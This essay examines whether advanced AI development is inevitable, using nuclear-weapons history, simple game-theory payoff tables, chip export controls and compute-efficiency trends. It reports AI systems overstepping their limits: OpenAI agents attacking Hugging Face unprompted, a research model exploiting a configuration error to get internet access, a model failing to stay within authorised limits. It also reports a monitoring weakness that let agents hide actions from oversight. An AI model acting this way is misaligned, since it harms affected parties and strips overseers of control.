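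Although Amodei thought AI's arrival was inevitable, his essay treats disaster as plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay, quotes him as calling the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He did not consider whether belief in the inevitable arrival of AI might also be self-fulfilling. Quartz took his message to be that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* reports that at Davos that month, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had considered going more slowly but said "geopolitical adversaries" prevented them.

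Less than eight months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

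He also said he had not supported the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave. Studying them, he said, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So he still believes that somebody will build powerful AI, but now treats the speed of development as something companies and governments can choose. This is a considerable change from January, although he allowed then that democracies could use a lead over China to take a little more care. He has kept the condition that China must not take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*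 reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft.

In the same sentence of the sequel, Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. One company can clearly stop, so by "infeasible" he must mean stopping everybody. But if others would carry on regardless, inevitability would give Anthropic just as much reason to continue as it does now. His willingness to stop suggests that his case for building depends more on the belief that careful developers can make AI safe than on inevitability.

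### Would the others really carry on?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disputes the claim that a pause is infeasible. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

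This challenges Chadwick's third premise, that at least one of the others will judge the technology worth building. Lifland says nobody has seriously tried to find out whether China would agree, without claiming to know that it would. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise never discussed an alternative to the hydrogen bomb with each other.

A determinist can point to how governments reacted to Amodei's September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". These are first reactions to a proposal that also involved keeping chips from China, and Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Some American politicians also disagree with Trump.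 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, though a bill is much harder to pass than to introduce.

Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's secrecy campaign, had questioned the third premise in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without properly examining the idea, although societies often slow or abandon valuable technologies. She also doubted that the race for AI was like an ordinary arms race. If the first builder is likely to lose control of its AI, and everyone suffers, then the winner gains nothing and a well-informed rival has its own reasons to hold back. A determinist would answer that rivals may not be well informed, and that the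 least worried of them will set the pace.

*Making AI Inevitable*, a paper from August 2025, argues that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are largely disagreements about the history of technology, such as whether progress will continue on its present course and how far ahead anyone can see. That casts doubt on the fourth premise, that somebody will succeed. The determinist's obvious reply is that AI has kept improving. The paper also argues that believing AGI will be transformative creates pressure to get it first, whether or not that belief is correct.

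### How expecting a race can start one

An example shows how this can happen. Two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to build a dangerous technology without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for A, and the same values apply to B with the roles reversed.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4 | 0 |
| A builds | 3 | 1 |

The best outcome for both is that neither builds. The worst for A is to refrain while B builds. If A thinks that B will build with probability p, refraining is worth 4(1 − p) on average and building is worth 3(1 − p) + p. Building is the better choice if

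3 − 2p > 4 − 4p,

which is true when p is greater than one half.

Suppose each side thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will build. Refraining is then worth 2.4 and building 2.2, so both refrain and each gets 4. If both put the chance at 60%, refraining is worth 1.6 and building 1.8, so both build and each gets 1. The technology and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ. In the second case, each side will discover that the other was building and conclude that it was right to expect this. A persuasive essay claiming that everybody will build can therefore help make that claim true. Fear of a German bomb similarly helped push the Allies to build their own, although Germany was not building one.

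Now suppose that building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a decisive advantage.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4 | 0 |
| A builds | 5 | 1 |

Building is now better for A by one point whatever B does, so A's beliefs about B make no difference. The same is true for B, so both will build and get 1, although each would have got 4 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and the game in the first table a stag hunt. Reassurance is enough to solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. A penalty of 2 for anyone who builds would reduce the bottom row to 3 and −1, and refraining would then be better whatever the other side did. Somebody would have to detect violations and impose the penalty.

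Grace described a third possibility, which she called a suicide race. Here both sides are destroyed if either one builds, so refusing never makes A worse off, and it helps whenever B also refuses.

Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these games the players are in. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins fits the game in the second table. Lifland's plan makes most sense in the first or third game, where an American pause could persuade China that holding back was safe or wise. In the second, a pause would just give China a chance to win. Amodei's evaluators could help in either of the first two games by letting companies see what their rivals were doing, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. But he proposes them mainly for companies in democratic countries, and his fear that authoritarian states will get ahead suggests that he expects China to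 play the second game.

The determinist's best reply concerns the number of players. Suppose that the first table is correct, but that there are 14 rivals and a single builder is enough to ruin things for those who refrain. If each has only a 5% chance of building, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

That is just over the threshold, so a country that trusted each of its rivals almost completely would still be better off building. The threshold is much harder to reach if the rivals' decisions depend on one another, or if only two or three of them can build.

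### A forecast and an excuse

People also say "it will happen anyway" to justify their own part in it. Drago considers this the main attraction of technocalvinism, and compares "the incentives made me do it" with the excuse of following orders. A forecast can be correct without excusing anyone, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could easily have hired somebody else.

The justification is stronger when the replacement would do more harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job at a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. Williams thought George might still be right to refuse, because adding up the results leaves out the importance of a person's own projects and commitments.

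Amodei's defence of Anthropic resembles the argument for taking George's job. He says that the company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, because competitors copy its safety practices. One could test this in principle by checking whether Anthropic makes its competitors more careful by enough to outweigh any extra speed it causes. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field, and he believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work will make AI turn out well. If Mowshowitz is right about the racing, Anthropic is partly creating the competitors it cites as a reason for building.

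The excuse also assumes that somebody else would do the same work at the same time, which is unlikely where skilled people are scarce. Drago mentions that Meta offered a single AI researcher a billion dollars. An engineer who joins a company in such a field probably adds to the total effort and so brings the result forward. Barnett and colleagues openly say they want this. They may be right that full automation will come eventually, but that doesn't make its earlier arrival inevitable. They can defend speeding it up only by showing that earlier is better.

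## How well the facts of AI fit the argument

Chadwick's reasoning had four steps: the idea of a bomb could not stay with one group, others would soon reach it, one of them would think a bomb worth building, and that one would succeed. All four have happened for AI models like those now on sale, which several companies in at least two countries have built. It is uncertain whether the same steps will happen for models that do not exist yet, including the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expects and that Amodei wants to approach more slowly. That depends on how companies get their ideas, who pays them, how much they must spend and whether they can obtain the chips.

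### How new ideas reach competitors

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published neither the training method nor the model's full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, and DeepSeek also described its training method. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests more easily than to everything users ask of it.

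A lag of months means ideas spread fast, but it is weak evidence of independent discovery. DeepSeek knew from o1 that long reasoning worked, much as the Soviet government knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. Its researchers could also read years of published American work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. Outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed.

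Secrecy would probably slow this spread but not stop it. Sophia Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Ord expects a leading AI project's key ideas to leak even with security as good as at Los Alamos, letting rivals stay close behind.

If the leaders in AI paused, competitors who mostly copy them would slow down, because they would soon have nothing new to copy, but competitors who can advance on their own would overtake the leaders. Chinese companies have stayed close behind for several years without taking a clear lead. This pattern suggests that they mostly copy, but a shortage of chips would produce it too.

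### Who pays, and why

Only one government funded a bomb project on the necessary scale before Hiroshima, but about a dozen companies now train large general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group in China, and Mistral in France.

Most of the companies developing AI models want to sell them to businesses and the public. The American armed forces are customers, but so far small ones. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That year Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about two hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project, without adjusting for inflation. It equals more than 1% of American gross domestic product,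 while the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% in 1944.

Commercial motives make Chadwick's third premise easier to satisfy. A half-finished bomb was useless, so a government had to commit to the whole expense before it got anything. An AI company can sell each model and use the income to develop the next, so it may never have to decide separately to build something dangerous.

But commercial motives are easier to change than military ones. In the inequality used earlier for nuclear weapons, a developer builds if pV > C + K, where K is the political penalty for building. A government can raise K for the companies on its territory with licences, liability or a ban, and nobody had that power over the governments of 1941. It is much less clear whether the American and Chinese governments would themselves build what they had forbidden their companies to build, and the companies' behaviour is no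 evidence about that.

### The price of leading and the price of following

Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. Few companies can afford that many of these chips, which do most of the computing for AI, and the leaders keep buying more. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

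Matching an existing model can cost less than developing the first one. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so a newcomer would have needed more money, but it is still a small sum for a model that competed with American ones.

Matching an earlier model gets easier because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a model that first took 100,000 chips to train, on the assumption that later developers train for the same length of time on the same kind of chip.

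| Years after the first model | Chips needed at a 3-fold yearly gain | Chips needed at a 60-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Less than one |

At the slower rate, a single chip would be enough after about ten and a half years, and at the faster rate, after less than three. Neither rate is certain to last that long, and it would be astonishing if the faster one did. But with estimates this far apart, a government cannot tell whether it has a decade or two years before a dangerous model becomes cheap to copy.

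If only the newest model is dangerous, only a handful of companies have to hold back. But if danger begins at a fixed level of ability, more and more people can reach it after the first developer does. Barak's claim that technologies go from impossible to inevitable as their cost falls fits AI better than nuclear weapons, because every bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

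### Chips compared with fissile material

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material, and their production is more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies make almost all the special memory the chips use. Barnett expects this concentration to last for some time because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. Uranium is harder to monopolise. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore in 1945, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run.

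The comparison fails once the first model is finished. Each new bomb needs its own fissile material, but anyone who has a trained model can copy it. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a few GPUs can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Hatz reports that the researchers who have developed the comparison in the most detail acknowledge this problem, and add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

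A better method can also make a bottleneck much less effective, as happened with uranium enrichment. American, British and Soviet teams all tried centrifuges during the war and gave up on them. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later made them work, and they were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord says that the improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering, so centrifuges could probably have worked during the war. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early. An estimate of how many chips a dangerous model needs could likewise prove too high if someone finds a better method.

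### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A former OpenAI researcher claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, but he may be wrong about some or all of the companies.

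On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the rental route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia and about twenty other places. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A model that needs 100,000 such chips requires more than a hundred times the threshold, and one that needs 10,000 requires about thirteen times the threshold.

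The rule adds together data centres that share computing work, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so renting a little from many of them may not keep a company under the threshold. The article adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers. The law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule requires a licence and is not a ban. Data centres that already serve such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days after the rule takes effect, or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

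The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies and raised their expenses, but have not kept them out of the race. Nor are they meant to stop the race, since American companies remain free to train whatever they like. In terms of Chadwick's argument, the controls affect who succeeds first and perhaps when, but hardly whether anyone does. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If China does so, the supply of chips will no longer depend on a few companies in countries friendly to the United States, and new chips will be harder for everyone to track.

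### Could anyone hide a large training run?

A cluster of 100,000 chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity and fills very large buildings, so it is hard to hide from satellites. Analysts can also follow power lines and purchase records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

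Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, because training a new model and running an old one for customers can look alike from outside. Barnett writes that methods for telling the two apart from inside the hardware are still prototypes, and would have to withstand governments' attempts to defeat them. Few governments will want foreign inspectors in their military data centres. A developer could also spread one training run over many small sites. This is less efficient, but leading companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to do it better.

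A large training run is easier to hide than the hydrogen bomb test that Vannevar Bush wanted to ban in 1952, and harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. For the next few years, an agreement limiting the largest runs seems technically possible if the countries accept some inspections. Improvements in efficiency will make such an agreement harder to enforce.

### The company pauses of 2026

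In the weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the two best-known American AI developers both stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause went further. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company says it fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the resumption three weeks later.

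The pause therefore lasted less than a month. OpenAI paused to make repairs and never suggested that it might not resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

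In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is closer to what restraint means for weapons, because the company had a finished product that customers would have paid for. But OpenAI still had the model and could keep learning from it.

These decisions count against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. OpenAI was in a close race and still stopped when it could see the danger and was at fault. The decisions are much weaker evidence that an industry can stop. OpenAI's competitors did not halt their own training when it did, and a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than one of a few years. If ten companies each spent a different month of the year repairing their security, most of them would still be training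 in any given month.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord, which no court can enforce, covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The companies could follow all its terms and still train models as fast as before.

The talks between the United States and China matter more to Chadwick's argument, because China is the rival Americans usually give as the reason for not stopping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would begin a dialogue by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced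 models before release, discuss how to keep people in command of them, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency's more general account said that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

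The summit did not limit what either country may build. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump, in a speech at the same gathering, said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. It adds that the details of the incident channel were not yet settled. The dispute over chips also continued, although The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm, hour-long meeting and says the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

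This is already more than the United States and the Soviet Union did about the hydrogen bomb. A warning channel could also stop an accident from looking like an attack. But a promise about military decisions is very hard to check, as the 1972 ban on biological weapons was. The two governments also have not publicly discussed whether each would slow down if the other did, which is the question Lifland wants them to ask.

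### Where the bomb is a poor guide

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history or policy to draw lessons for AI. The works describe several important differences between the two technologies, some of which support the case for inevitability and some of which weaken it.

Because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has many civilian uses, most of the scholars reject the term "arms race" for competition in AI as a whole, though they accept it for some military uses. Determinists can argue that a technology useful to nearly everyone will attract more builders than the bomb did. But civilian usefulness also makes a partial stop easier to accept. If developers stopped training more capable models, people could keep using the existing ones, whereas a state that gives up the bomb keeps no part of it.

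Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. AI therefore has more potential builders, but governments have authority over these companies. An agreement between states is more complicated as a result, because each government must control its companies as well as itself.

No event has made the danger of AI as plain to everyone as Hiroshima made the danger of the bomb. That single explosion in 1945 also proved that the weapon worked. AI improves through a series of releases, each a little better than the last, and each encourages competitors by proving that one more step is possible. The scholars in the review often mention the lack of international agreement about the risks. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the industry but did not persuade Washington to limit development.

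There is also no agreed point at which an AI model becomes dangerous. Frisch and Peierls could estimate a critical mass, and later measurements could correct their number, which was badly wrong. Barnett admits that nobody knows what abilities a model will have before its developers train it, or how to measure whether it could cause a catastrophe on its own. That makes it hard to write an agreement to stop at a certain point.

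Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It supplies ideas such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and reminds people that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious proposals. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan of 1946 as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals will probably see an AI plan that locks in one country's lead the same way. That is a problem for Amodei's proposal to slow development while keeping chips from China.

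Her defence may be too generous. If similarities provide lessons and differences provide warnings, hardly any comparison could fail. She also left out works that discussed the analogy but didn't examine a nuclear case in enough detail or made no recommendations for AI. Researchers who thought the analogy was a waste of time were less likely to write such papers. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence that it leads them to correct conclusions.

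### Can governments lose the option to stop?

*The Closing Window* treats inevitability as something that can become true of a technology, while most people who debate it assume it is either true or not. Barnett asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today could still do so if they changed their minds, and answers that they may lose the ability without noticing.

He starts from a plan for stopping in which countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and check one another's compliance. People could go on using existing models. He then lists 15 developments that would make this plan harder or impossible to carry out. They fall into four groups: chips that governments can't track or monitor, training methods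 that need less computing or can run on scattered chips, the creation or release of a dangerous model, and political changes.

He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse. Two are progress in efficiency and entirely new methods of building AI, since researchers cannot forget what they have learned. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive without human help. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that all of them are gone. By contrast, he thinks governments could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, weak enforcement, or the political influence of AI companies.

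This fits the nuclear record quite well. Governments have known since 1945 that a bomb can work, but they have repeatedly changed their minds about whether to build one. Barnett recommends cheap steps that would keep the option open, such as chips that report their location, limits on the spread of chipmaking equipment, mandatory reports from developers, and talks with China. He wants governments to act early because nobody can identify a point of no return in advance.

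These steps do little about the progress in efficiency that he considers almost irreversible. If the faster estimate in the table were right, tracking large clusters would lose most of its value within three years, however well governments did it. Only restrictions on research would keep the option open for long, and those would be burdensome and hard to enforce. They could mean regularly interviewing researchers about their work, which is a serious intrusion when governments have not yet agreed that the danger exists. His argument for acting early also applies equally well in any year, because the point of no return is always unknown, so it cannot show that now is the right time or that it is not already too late.

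He has a partial answer on efficiency. If governments know where the chips are, fewer people can use a new method to train a dangerous model in secret, so tracking keeps the option open for longer, even when it can't do so permanently. The steps seem worth taking for that reason, but they can't achieve as much as the title implies.

### What waiting is worth

The value of that time depends on what people learn in it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a mathematical paper by two MIT economists, distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. Developers learn by doing when they make a technology more powerful or use it more widely and see what happens. They learn by waiting when they find out more about the technology at its present scale through research and experience. Learning by doing is risky if nobody can reverse the change, while waiting delays the benefits.

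A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose that expanding a technology is worth 10 a year to society if it is safe and costs society 30 a year if it is dangerous. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and nobody can undo the expansion. Expanding now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

a year, or 4 over two years. If a year's wait would reveal whether the technology is safe, society could expand in the second year only in that case. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much, although it gives up a year of benefits. If there is only a probability q that the wait will settle the matter, waiting is worth 8q + 2(1 − q), which is more than 4 if q is greater than one third. If people can learn only by doing, q is zero and the wait is wasted.

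A company that bears only a third of the harm may choose differently. Expanding is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 a year to it, or 12 over two years, while waiting is worth at most 8. It will therefore expand even if waiting would certainly reveal the truth.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator limit how far a company may expand the technology in each period and revise the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much harm the company ignores. This is because the company is keener to expand than society is, so if it goes more slowly than the limit allows, it has probably learned something that would make society want to slow down too. They also prove that, of the policies with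 this guarantee, only this kind of limit would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later.

In hindsight, they consider the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They do not claim that a limit was overdue. They wrote this in a version dated June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

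Their model has one company and one regulator, and so it leaves out the rivals on whom Chadwick's whole argument rests. Adding one to the example changes the result. Suppose that waiting would certainly settle the question, but that with probability r another country expands the technology during the year. Everyone then suffers if it is dangerous, while the country that waited misses the first year's benefits. In that case its expected result is 8 − 12 = −4, so waiting is worth

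8(1 − r) − 4r = 8 − 12r,

which is more than 4 only if r is less than one third. With two independent rivals, each with a 10% chance of going ahead, r is 19% and waiting is still better. With five such rivals r is 41%, and the country does better by expanding at once, even though it would gain more if all six waited.
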